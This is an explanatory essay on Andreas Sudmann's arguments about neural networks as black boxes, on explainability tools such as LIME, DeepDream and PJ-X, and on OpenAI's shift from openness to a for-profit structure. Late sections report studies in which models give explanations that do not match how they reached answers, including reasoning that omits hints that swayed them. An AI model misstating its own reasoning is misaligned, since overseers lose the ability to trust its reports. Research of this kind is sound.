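# Andreas Sudmann on deep learning as a black box and the politics of OpenAI

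## The essay, its author and its two questions

*On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is an essay on deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, by Andreas Sudmann, a German media scholar who then taught at Ruhr University Bochum. Deep learning uses neural networks, which are programs of many simple connected units that learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights. A network is deep when it has several layers between input and output. Sudmann asks whether deep learning is a black box that nobody can open, meaning a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they don't know or can't understand. He also asks whether OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company and now the maker of ChatGPT, was credible when it promised to democratize AI, which he takes to mean wider access to the technology and more insight into it.

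Sudmann's answer to the first question is "only partly". The mathematics of deep learning is fairly simple, and researchers can record what every unit in a network does, which they cannot do with a living brain. But they have trouble understanding how millions of units work together. Sudmann accepts that this problem is real but thinks the public debate exaggerates it. He is more critical of the tools meant to explain networks, which in his view show which parts of an input mattered but not the reasoning.

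Sudmann is more pessimistic in the introduction to *The Democratization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a book he edited that contains a second version of the essay. There he calls neural networks "fundamentally opaque". In both texts, researchers can measure everything but understand little of it. If the trouble is only that the units interact in complicated ways, research may overcome it, whereas a fundamental opacity would be permanent.

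Sudmann is sceptical about OpenAI and admits to being tempted to write the whole thing off as a PR stunt, but stops short of calling its promise a sham. The company published papers and released software tools, as Facebook and Microsoft did, and it seemed more interested in the race to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at virtually every intellectual task, than in any political programme. Sudmann also doubts that releasing tools can democratize AI, in the sense of shared control, while people have so little say over their own data. The essay ends with the wider question of how learning algorithms change "instrumental rationality", the habit of treating the world as something to calculate and control.

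### Where the essay came from

Sudmann came to AI from film and television, with earlier books on the Danish film movement Dogma 95, American independent cinema and television series. In 2016 Sudmann completed the habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, and from May to October 2017 held a fellowship at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS) in Bochum. The center's project description, *Deep Learning as a Black Box, “OpenAI” and the Internet*, already contains both questions. CAIS then paid for an international conference in Bochum in 2018. The announcement at HfG Karlsruhe, a university of arts and design, raised the question of how anyone can study the politics of machine learning if many computer scientists themselves regard neural networks as opaque.

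The essay first came out in the journal *Digital Culture & Society* (volume 4, issue 1). Sudmann (2019) revised and slightly extended it for the edited book, which grew partly out of the conference. He kept the same answers and mostly added clarifications of method, along with harsher criticism of the explanation tools and a note that OpenAI had meanwhile become a "capped-profit" company.

### How a layered network learns

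Suppose a network has to tell whether a photograph shows a cat. The photograph enters as a long list of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each point. A unit in the first layer takes some of these numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds everything up together with a constant b, and passes on

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where f is a simple function, for instance one that turns negative results into zero. The second layer does the same with the results of the first, and so on up to the output, a number that stands for "cat".

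At the start the weights are random and the output is worthless. During training, the software compares the output with the label that a person gave the photograph and computes an error E. It then works backwards through the layers to find how strongly each weight affected the error, a procedure that engineers call backpropagation, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

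new w = old w − η · ∂E/∂w.

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After thousands or millions of such steps, the network also gives mostly correct answers for photographs outside the training set.

Sudmann describes the result as a hierarchy. The lowest layer handles lines and edges, the next ones handle parts such as a face or legs, and the last layer classifies the whole object. These roles emerge in training without engineers assigning them, and this is where the black box problem begins. People choose the number of layers and the rule for changing the weights, but the final weights depend on the examples, and nobody set them for a reason that one could look up.

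Researchers developed the basics of this approach in the 1940s and 1950s, but the field treated it as a dead end for most of the time since. Sudmann dates the turn to 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their contest-era paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (reprinted 2017), describes the network, which had 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, using graphics processors, which are computer-game chips that carry out many calculations at once.

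Both versions of the essay and the book's introduction credit the Toronto team with cutting the error rate by more than half, which is an overstatement. The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. By that measure, Krizhevsky and colleagues had an error rate of 15.3%, about 42% lower than the runner-up's 26.2%.

Large companies took an interest nonetheless. Google and Facebook hired leading researchers, including Hinton and Yann LeCun, and Google bought the start-up DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Sudmann finds their interest unsurprising because they already had enormous stores of user data, and deep learning let them use it to tag photographs, target advertisements or recommend products. AlphaGo also got humanities scholars interested. Before 2016, few scholars outside the sciences, apart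 from philosophers of mind and cognitive psychologists, had looked at neural networks in any detail.

### The politics of what goes into AI

Sudmann thought this new literature lacked a "media-political" view, by which he means a view of the political side of the infrastructure that produces AI, whatever anyone later uses the AI for. The term has other possible meanings. Media politics could mean the relation between media and politics, in which case one would ask how AI changes the way politics reaches the public. It could also rest on the claim that every medium is political in itself. Or, since most writers on the subject have mass media in mind, it could mean the portrayal of AI in film and television.

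Sudmann takes his central concept from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who distinguished intermediaries, which pass something on unchanged, from mediators, which alter what passes through them. For Sudmann, everything that helps to produce and shape AI is a mediator, and every mediator matters politically. Only some mediators are media in the narrower sense, meaning things that store, process or transmit information or let people communicate. Sudmann prefers to keep even that definition loose and to ask in each case what one learns by looking at a thing as a medium. He calls the usually invisible media and infrastructure on which AI depends "infra-medial conditions". According to a 2019 footnote, "infra" refers to a level that people generally do not see, such as code.

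Sudmann never takes a single system apart along these lines, but the Toronto network is a convenient one to try it on:

- The data set came first. Its organisers had settled on a thousand categories, and the network could answer with nothing outside them.
- Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, had decided what the photographs showed.
- The chips left their mark on the design. One graphics processor had too little memory for the whole network, so Krizhevsky and colleagues spread it over two and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers.
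- For the code, the team wrote its own routines and published them. Developers today usually start from a ready-made library such as Google's TensorFlow, which HfG Karlsruhe mentions together with Mechanical Turk as something AI depends on.
- Then there is the law. Copyright and data protection rules bear on whether anyone may copy photographs from the web by the million, and Sudmann expressly counts legal matters among the "mediators and media" of the black box problem.

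The data set, the chips and the code are also media in the narrow sense. A labelling worker or a statute hardly is.

Sudmann's own example of a medium that makes a difference is video. Some networks had recently begun to recognise actions and hand gestures, and their developers had trained them on hundreds of thousands of short clips. Still photographs would not have done. A second example works less well. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay, which Twitter users soon taught to produce racist and antisemitic statements, and Sudmann takes this as evidence that prejudice in AI comes from people, above all from those who label the data. But nobody had labelled anything in that case. The users supplied the offending sentences themselves, so Tay supports the point about data and says little about the labelling workers. (In 2018 Sudmann wrote flatly that algorithms do not produce the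 prejudice; the 2019 version softens this to "not so much".)

The concept's breadth is also a problem. If everything that shapes AI is a mediator, and every mediator is political, the concept doesn't help us decide which mediators matter most. Sudmann would probably not mind, since the essay argues against any single theory for all the political problems of AI. The 2019 version adds a comparison to show why. There is a strong political interest in hiding how autonomous weapons are developed and how they work, whereas with AI that changes people's jobs, it may matter more to disclose all the mediators. The value of openness would therefore have to be judged case by case. That seems right, though it leaves the difficult judgments to whoever studies each case.

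Sudmann says media studies has "nothing or little" to contribute to opening the black box technically, but it can study the social and cultural conditions and effects of the problem, and how computer scientists themselves treat it as a political matter. Many media scholars also see it as their job to follow how knowledge changes as it moves between disciplines. Sudmann warns that this may take a while, since most humanities scholars still knew little about machine learning when he wrote.

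### Two ideas of the black box

The historian Philipp von Hilgers traces the term "black box" to the Second World War and the magnetron, a component of radar sets. People also use it for an aircraft's flight recorder, which is meant to reveal information. Sudmann takes his sense of the term from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who defined a black box in a 1961 footnote as a device that performs a definite operation, although we do not necessarily know anything about the structure by which it does so.

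Latour described a different kind of opacity, which comes from success. When a machine runs well, people attend only to what goes in and what comes out, and so "the more science and technology succeed, the more opaque and obscure they become". This is mostly harmless. A driver can ignore the engine because a mechanic understands it. Sudmann observes that with deep learning, even the specialists seem not to understand how the system works. Researchers at Mount Sinai hospital in New York built a program called Deep Patient that predicted diseases remarkably well, including schizophrenia, but they could not tell how it did so. Doctors who want to treat someone based on such a prediction need a reason for it.

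Sudmann's motto for the essay is a 1976 remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who denied that programs are black boxes because people designed them and "we can open them up and look inside". This was fair for programs whose rules someone had written. It is still easy to look inside a trained network, but one finds 60 million numbers instead of written rules. Latour's vocabulary fits such a network oddly. In his terms, an intermediary behaves like a black box because its output is predictable from its input, and a mediator does not. A neural network is opaque in Wiener's sense, yet its developers often cannot predict what it will do with a new input, so it is both a black box and a mediator.

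Sudmann also discusses the media theorist Alexander Galloway, for whom a black box is a function that is defined more or less completely by its inputs and outputs and reveals nothing else about itself. Sudmann objects that in unsupervised learning, a network trains on examples without given outputs. This seems to miss Galloway's point, because once trained, such a network turns inputs into outputs like any other. A distinction by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, which Sudmann added in 2019, is more useful. Opacity may come from corporate or state secrecy, from a lack of technical education, or from the nature and scale of the algorithms. Disclosure laws can address the first kind and teaching people to read code can address the second, but neither would have helped the developers of Deep Patient understand how it worked.

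Sudmann has since moved to the University of Bonn and turned to the use of AI in research. The group that Sudmann has coordinated there since 2020, How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?, lists a German chapter from 2020 on neural networks as a black box and a larger project on the same theme, now on hold. Sudmann, Echterhölter and Schröter (2025) again trace the opacity of neural networks to the interplay of their units, which gives a network abilities that nobody programmed into it. They add that this raises new problems for science, where researchers may need transparency and control. Their chapter, written mainly in 2019, appears in *How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?* There is less evidence of later work on the essay's other question, but according to the group's *News & Events* page, Sudmann gave a keynote in Stockholm in March 2024 titled "The Democratization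 of Artificial Intelligence. A Critique."

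## Three tools meant to open the black box

Joel Dudley, one of the researchers behind Deep Patient, said, "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work." Sudmann quotes the remark and calls the assumption behind it somewhat misleading. The Deep Patient paper is useful for checking this because it describes fairly precisely what the researchers did know.

Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Patient*, started from the hospital records of about 700,000 patients. They turned each patient into a list of 41,072 numbers, most of which count how often a diagnosis, a drug or a laboratory test appears in the file. A layer of 500 units compresses this list, x, into 500 numbers, y, and then tries to rebuild the list as z:

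y = s(Wx + b)

z = s(Wᵀy + b′)

W is the table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, b and b′ are constants, and s converts every result to a number between 0 and 1. The software first blanks out some entries at random, and training adjusts the weights until z is as close as possible to the complete list. To fill the gaps, the network has to learn which entries tend to occur together. Two more layers of the same kind follow, and the last represents each patient as 500 numbers. Miotto and colleagues used a different technique for the predictions, the "random forest", a set of 100 decision trees whose combined result is a probability. They trained one for each of 78 diseases on the records of 200,000 other patients.

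They then tested the program on 76,214 patients who had received new diagnoses in 2014. Their main measure was the chance that the program would give a higher score to a patient who developed a disease than to one who did not; guessing would yield 0.5. The average was 0.773, against 0.659 for the same forests working from the raw records. It was 0.853 for schizophrenia but below 0.6 for high blood pressure, so Sudmann's "astonishingly well" fits some diseases much better than others. The records counted how often doctors had ordered a test but left out the result, so a high score may partly reflect what a doctor already suspected.

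Sudmann is right that the mathematics is simple here, since the two lines above describe most of what a layer of Deep Patient does. His other point, that researchers can measure every unit, comes from Roland Memisevic, then chief scientist of the deep learning company TwentyBN. Memisevic says that if a network mistakes a dog for a cat, it is easy to find out that certain ear shapes caused the error. But he concedes that the whole is more than the sum of its parts, which makes it hard to understand how the units interact.

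That concession considerably weakens the claim. Anyone with the program can print out the 500 numbers for a patient, but there are no names for what they represent. The dog example works because people already have a word for ears. Miotto and colleagues admit that the features "are not easily interpretable" and suggest pairing the program with a tool that helps doctors see what drove each prediction. Sudmann discusses three tools roughly like this.

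### LIME and the deleted word

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the black box's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, all without looking inside the black box.

Suppose a program rates film reviews, and somebody wants to know why it thinks that a review with the words "superb" and "dull" is probably positive. LIME deletes words and asks again. The numbers here are invented:

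| Words left in the review | Program's probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| superb, dull | 0.70 |
| superb | 0.90 |
| dull | 0.20 |
| neither | 0.40 |

A simple formula reproduces all four results. It starts at 0.40, adds 0.50 if "superb" is present and subtracts 0.20 if "dull" is present. The explanation is that "superb" counted strongly for the verdict and "dull" counted weakly against it.

With longer texts no formula fits perfectly, so LIME looks for the best compromise:

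ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the black box, x the input and G a family of simple models g. The term Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice means an upper limit on the number of words in the explanation. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ records which words each copy still contains. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks as a copy becomes less like the original, so the simple model has to be right mainly for copies close to this one review. For photographs, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

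Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations help people judge a classifier. They deliberately trained a bad one to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. Then they showed 27 people ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten people trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a clue it might be using. After the same people saw LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

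Sudmann finds it exaggerated to call LIME's output an explanation "in any profound sense". He describes LIME as an experimental system that only highlights the important elements of an input. In the 2019 version, he adds that without access to the reasoning, such tools can hardly deliver the full access, transparency and control that people expect from a democratic AI.

The film reviews illustrate his point. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the program gives 0.8 for "not bad", 0.5 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.5 for neither word. If all four cases count equally, the best formula credits "not" with 0.35 and "bad" with −0.05. This makes "bad" look almost irrelevant, although the program clearly responded to the combination. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful simple model when a black box is strongly non-linear even close to the input, though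 one can estimate how poor the fit is. They were less concerned about chance in the choice of altered copies and called the method "fairly robust" to it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees to some extent and argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

Still, the people in the husky test didn't need the classifier's reasoning to learn the one thing they had to know about it.

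### DeepDream and the dumbbell

DeepDream reverses the training procedure. In training, the photographs stay as they are and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the software changes the picture, step by step, in whatever direction makes a chosen part of the network respond more strongly:

new image = old image + η · ∂a/∂(image),

where a is the strength of the response and η the step size.

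Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, describe two uses. The first starts from random noise and strengthens the output for "banana" until something like a banana appears, provided that a further rule keeps neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in real photographs. The second starts from an ordinary photograph and amplifies whatever a chosen layer detects. If a cloud looks a little like a bird, each new version looks more like one. Lower layers produce strokes and ornaments, and higher layers produce whole animals. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *DeepDream*, released the code two weeks later and gave the technique its lasting name. Sudmann mixes the two uses when he describes the software working on pictures labelled as cats that contain no cats, because the famous dreamlike images are made by choosing a layer and need no label.

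Sudmann thinks DeepDream's pictures show that a network is not entirely mysterious, because it amplifies familiar features, but also that it may respond to things people ignore. He doubts that DeepDream does much to democratize AI, in the sense of giving people insight and control, but grants that it offers an aesthetic way to reflect on opacity. It may also have inspired artists. He mentions the Paris collective Obvious, which said it wanted to democratize AI through art, sold a computer-generated portrait at Christie's, and drew criticism for using someone else's algorithm.

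Generated images can show what a network has wrongly learned. When Mordvintsev and colleagues had a network generate pictures of dumbbells, the pictures included muscular arms, apparently because the network had never seen a dumbbell that nobody was holding. Looking through its millions of weights would hardly have revealed this. But a picture of the network's ideal dumbbell does not explain why it recognised one in a particular photograph.

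### PJ-X and the hungry bear

*Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016) presents PJ-X, the Pointing and Justification model, which answers questions about photographs, names the activities in them, and explains its answers in words. The model first divides the picture into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and gives each cell a weight, which determines how much that cell counts towards the answer. This grid of weights is called an attention map. After answering, the model computes a second map from the picture, the question and the answer, and a language component uses this map to write an explanation word by word. Asked what a person is doing, the model may answer "skiing" and add that the person is on a snowy hill wearing skis.

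Park and colleagues trained the model to write these sentences using human explanations. For activities, they had people complete phrases such as "I can tell the person is juggling because …", three times for each of about 18,000 pictures. For questions, they collected one explanation per training example. Sudmann writes that every training picture came with three questions and ten answers to each, but that describes the older collection from which Park and colleagues took their questions. Judges rated the model's sentence at least as good as a human one in 33.6% of cases for questions and 26.4% for activities.

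A model that learns from such sentences learns what people find convincing, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. They distinguish introspective explanations, which reflect how a network reached its decision, from justifications, which cite supporting evidence "without necessarily reflecting" that process. The sentences are justifications, whereas the maps are supposed to provide some introspection. The two can differ widely. For the pictures of activities, Park and colleagues also had people mark the regions that justify the label. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking of regions and 0 means no relation, the map behind the explanation scored 0.37 against the human markings, and the map behind the decision only 0.04. The model pointed roughly where people would point, but it had based its decision on something else. It also gave reasons for wrong answers, such as when it was shown a swimming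 bear and answered that the bear was eating, "because it is hungry and likes food".

Sudmann therefore seems right that PJ-X is far from explaining its own internal operations. He speculates that a machine may need some kind of self-consciousness to do so, and that deep learning must first understand reasoning, planning and causal relationships. For the moment, he writes, deep learning "only provides correlations, but no profound causal explanations". In the 2019 version he adds that laws and other regulations "definitely require causal explanations", and that it is misleading or exaggerated to speak of explainable AI as long as the models can't deal adequately with causality.

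### What caused the output, and what the model knows about causes

This argument conflates what caused a model to produce a certain output with whether the model represents cause and effect in the world. An engineer can completely explain why a barometer's needle moved, even though the barometer has no representation of what causes storms. A doctor who knows a great deal about the causes of a disease may still be wrong about what prompted a particular diagnosis. Park and colleagues remark that people's explanations don't always match their initial reasoning.

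LIME gives a crude causal explanation in the first sense. It deletes a word and observes what the program then does, which is an experiment on the program and so shows more than a correlation. The word may not have the same effect on anything outside the program.

Which sense the law needs depends on the case, and Sudmann names no statute. Somebody whose loan application a bank has rejected will probably want to know which entries in the file led to the decision, and whether the bank was allowed to use them. Answering that doesn't require a theory of why people default. Medical treatment is different, because a factor that predicts illness may not cause it. If Deep Patient raised its estimate of a patient's risk because doctors had ordered many tests, a good tool could reveal that, and the patient's doctor would learn something useful about the program, but ordering fewer tests would not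 make anyone healthier. Sudmann's demand for knowledge of causes is reasonable in medicine but too strong as a general condition for calling AI explainable.

### Whether the box can be opened at all

The essay's view that people exaggerate the problem is compatible with the "fundamentally opaque" networks in Sudmann's introduction if "fundamentally" refers to where the opacity comes from. Burrell argues in *How the machine thinks* that machine learning itself is opaque because its algorithms calculate in a very large number of dimensions at once, and people do not reason on that scale. In that sense opacity is part of the technique from the start, though research may still reduce it. But the introduction also asks to what extent transparency is possible at all, which sounds more like a permanent barrier, and Sudmann doesn't settle which reading is right.

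In *Beyond Human* (2020), the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argues more fully for the barrier. She holds that deep networks form their own abstractions, which humans at present have no adequate way to represent. Her example is AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. She calls the relation between such abstractions and human concepts "incommensurability", a term from the philosophy of science for ways of thinking that have no common measure. If she is right, any translation into human concepts will lose something essential.

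Sudmann approaches the same question by contrasting Galloway's sealed box with the opposite view, held by the French sociologist Michel Callon. Callon argued that if a black box does not adequately model how a system works, one can and must open it, and a "swarm of new actors" will come out. Deep Patient is a good counterexample to Sudmann's objection to Galloway, because its network trained without given outputs, yet the finished program still takes in a patient's record and puts out 78 probabilities.

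Callon's advice works rather well on Deep Patient, even if nobody can read the weights. From the paper alone, we can identify the doctors who ordered the tests, the hospital's scheme for grouping diagnosis codes, and a physician who removed diseases from the list if they couldn't be predicted from records alone. Sudmann wants media studies to open the black box in this way. We learn who shaped the program, though a doctor still can't find out why a given patient received a high score.

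### Following a model's steps

By 2025, researchers could do part of what Sudmann had found lacking in the three tools. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, where they work. A language model continues a text by predicting the next word or part of a word. Since single units in such a model rarely stand for one thing, the researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the first. The second network has 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name. The researchers then traced which features had activated which others on the way to an answer.

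In one test, the model had to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which contributed to the answer "Austin". To check this, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, and it answered "Sacramento". In another test, they described a pregnant patient with several symptoms and had the model suggest what else to ask. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the text had not named it, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. When they suppressed those features, it suggested asking about appetite instead. Tracing a suggestion to a suspected condition in this way comes close to the rationale that the doctors in Sudmann's example wanted from Deep Patient.

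Such results make the complaint that the tools only highlight parts of an input outdated, since Texas was not in the input. They also count against the idea that a machine would need self-consciousness before anyone could explain its operations, since outsiders did the explaining. Sudmann's remark about planning is dated too, because when the model wrote rhyming verse, it often represented a rhyme word internally before it began the line. Fazi's barrier looks less absolute than it did, at least for the steps that people have managed to name. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the result while another worked out the last digit, a method that schools don't teach but that is easy enough to describe.

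Much of Memisevic's concession still stands. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it could take a person hours to follow the steps behind a few dozen words. They also traced these steps in an imitation of the model, which does not always work like the original, so they needed experiments on the model itself.

Sudmann's scepticism about PJ-X has held up best. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but Lindsey and colleagues had found that it used a different method. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, measured such mismatches in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model received multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor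 favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the suggested answer, presumably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and their percentages may well be different. But anyone who has to justify a decision made with such a model, to a patient or a court, would be unwise to rely on the model's own explanation without checking it independently.

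## OpenAI's promise of openness and what became of it

Sudmann's other question is about how OpenAI describes itself. We can now check that description against the company's own pages, founders' emails that came out in a lawsuit, and tax filings.

In the post announcing OpenAI, its founders said they wanted to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to make a profit, and to spread it as evenly as possible. Sudmann looked for an explanation of how they meant to do this and found only one sentence on the company's mission page, about papers, software tools and blog posts. Since OpenAI's big competitors offered the same, he asks what entitled it to its special status as a nonprofit, though he grants that it may have started the current wave of work on safe AI. He suspects that companies publish their AI mainly to show what they can do, outdo each other and attract rare talent.

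### What the founders promised

The essay gets some facts about OpenAI's founding wrong. Sudmann dates it to October 2015, but OpenAI (2015) announced it on 11 December. He also writes that the founders, most prominently Elon Musk and Sam Altman, "invested" more than $1 billion, but a group of people and companies had pledged to donate $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Journalists made the same mistake at the time. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, wrote that technology giants had banded together "to invest $1 billion".

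Most of the promised donations never arrived. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce a billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others didn't give. Sudmann mentions the large sum as a reason to be wary of OpenAI's idealism. With hindsight, the shortage of money matters more, because it led OpenAI to seek investors.

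The wording of the promise has also changed. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the founding post on the day it appeared. In that version, the founders want AI to be as evenly distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same phrase. The word "safely" is missing from OpenAI's page today, and also from Sudmann's quotation of the page, which he consulted in March 2018. He was therefore judging a less guarded promise than the one the founders had made.

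Sudmann also overlooked a qualification when he called the sentence about papers and tools "basically all" that OpenAI had to say on the subject. In an undated copy of the mission page containing that sentence, OpenAI then says it will not keep information private "for private benefit", but expects eventually to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns. Sudmann treats democratizing AI as the company's central claim, but neither this page nor the founding post contains the word "democratize". OpenAI had promised to distribute AI and its benefits widely. That can simply mean that many people get to use it, while Sudmann was looking for insight and shared control.

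His conclusion that OpenAI was mostly racing to build general AI holds up well, though the company was open about this aim. The same mission page says the goal is to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI). In May 2015, as TechEmails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* documents, Altman asked Musk about a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit while its staff received "startup-like compensation". A month later Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals, because a distributed future seemed safest. The race therefore had a political idea behind it, though a thin one. Two of Altman's co-founders, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were unsure about it and asked him in September 2017 how AGI connected to "your political goals", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history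 of mistrust*.

### From publishing to withholding

Sudmann did not expect OpenAI to become secretive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had compared open AI to handing everyone a dangerous button. Sudmann replied that keeping all the relevant knowledge secret could not be an option for OpenAI because "it would destroy the company's very identity".

Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, already saw this differently. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, he wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that AI might improve very suddenly. He feared that if OpenAI published everything, someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could build an unsafe system. He therefore thought it would make sense for OpenAI to be less open as it came closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he explained, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He added that it was "totally OK to not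 share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI released this exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had known all along. In its own summary, it cut Sutskever's sentence off at that point. The full sentence, which VentureBeat quotes, adds in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Sudmann had guessed something very close to this from the outside.

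OpenAI disclosed part of this publicly in its Charter, published in April 2018, a month after Sudmann consulted the website. It was still publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It said it would instead share more research on safety, policy and standards.

OpenAI first acted on the Charter's clause in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited the clause and explained that OpenAI would release only a much smaller version and a technical paper. OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data because it feared people would use the model for fake news, spam or impersonation. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether withholding them was right, but criticised OpenAI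 for hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and the full model after nine months. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", although outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

GPT-2 is a fairly good example of caution that did not end in secrecy. It also supports Sudmann's doubt that anyone can democratize AI, in the sense of shared control, without also democratizing data. OpenAI collected the 8 million web pages for training by following links that Reddit users had posted and other users had voted up. The people who wrote the pages had no say in how they were used. OpenAI later published part of the collection.

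OpenAI withheld much more about GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The technical report gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, and OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Competition is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement about not keeping information private for private benefit. OpenAI could reply that, under its Charter, it must be at the cutting edge to have any influence on how AGI affects society. But by that argument, anything that helps OpenAI compete counts as a public benefit, and any of its rivals could argue the same.

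In August 2025 OpenAI partly reversed course and released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone may download, use and modify the weights of the two models, but OpenAI did not publish their training data or release the weights of its strongest models.

Taken literally, Sudmann's claim about identity remains untested, because OpenAI has never kept everything secret. But if he meant that the company could not survive as OpenAI without sharing its main research, he was wrong. It withheld the design of its most important product and kept its name, and by its own account hundreds of millions of people were using the free version of ChatGPT every day in early 2024. For Sutskever, at least, openness had never depended on sharing the science. Outsiders could not have known that in 2018, though the mission page contained a hint.

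### Money and control

In March 2019 OpenAI set up the "capped-profit" company that Sudmann's revised essay mentions. OpenAI (2019) said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal form let it raise that much while putting its mission first. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in. If a first-round investment of $10 million later yielded $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the company. Only a minority of the board could hold financial stakes, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

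In a footnote, Sudmann calls the new form "telling" but doesn't explain why. His main text refers to OpenAI's "former status" as a nonprofit, which is only partly right because the nonprofit still existed and was in charge. He still had reason to be suspicious, because a cap of 100 times the investment allowed large profits and the company had begun by promising to be free from financial obligations.

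Those obligations grew. According to The Fletcher School, Microsoft initially invested $1 billion and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board. In late 2024 other investors put in money on the condition that it would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company with no cap on returns. The nonprofit's control had already proved weaker than its formal powers suggested. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

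The company changed form again in October 2025, becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% and rights to further shares.

| Form | Investors' return | The nonprofit's share | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit (2015) | None | Everything | Nonprofit board |
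| Capped-profit company (2019) | Up to 100 times the investment in the first round | Everything above the caps | Nonprofit board |
| Public benefit corporation (2025) | No cap | About 26%, plus rights to more | Nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors |

The change benefits the foundation, which can start spending long before investors would have reached their caps. But if AGI makes OpenAI enormously valuable, most of the gain will now go to other shareholders.

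The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to the change on several conditions. In decisions about safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation's board can demand safeguards and stop the release of a model. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, predicted that "safety will be prioritized" (Claims Journal, 2026).

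Lawyers from two advocacy groups are less confident. In a report for their campaign, Not For Private Gain (2026), they call the restructuring "a major loss for the public", though they concede that the committee has used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. Their main objection is that everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board when they wrote in September, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves. They also found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help with oversight. This seems the more serious weakness, because a committee of part-time directors can stop a release only if someone tells it about a problem in time.

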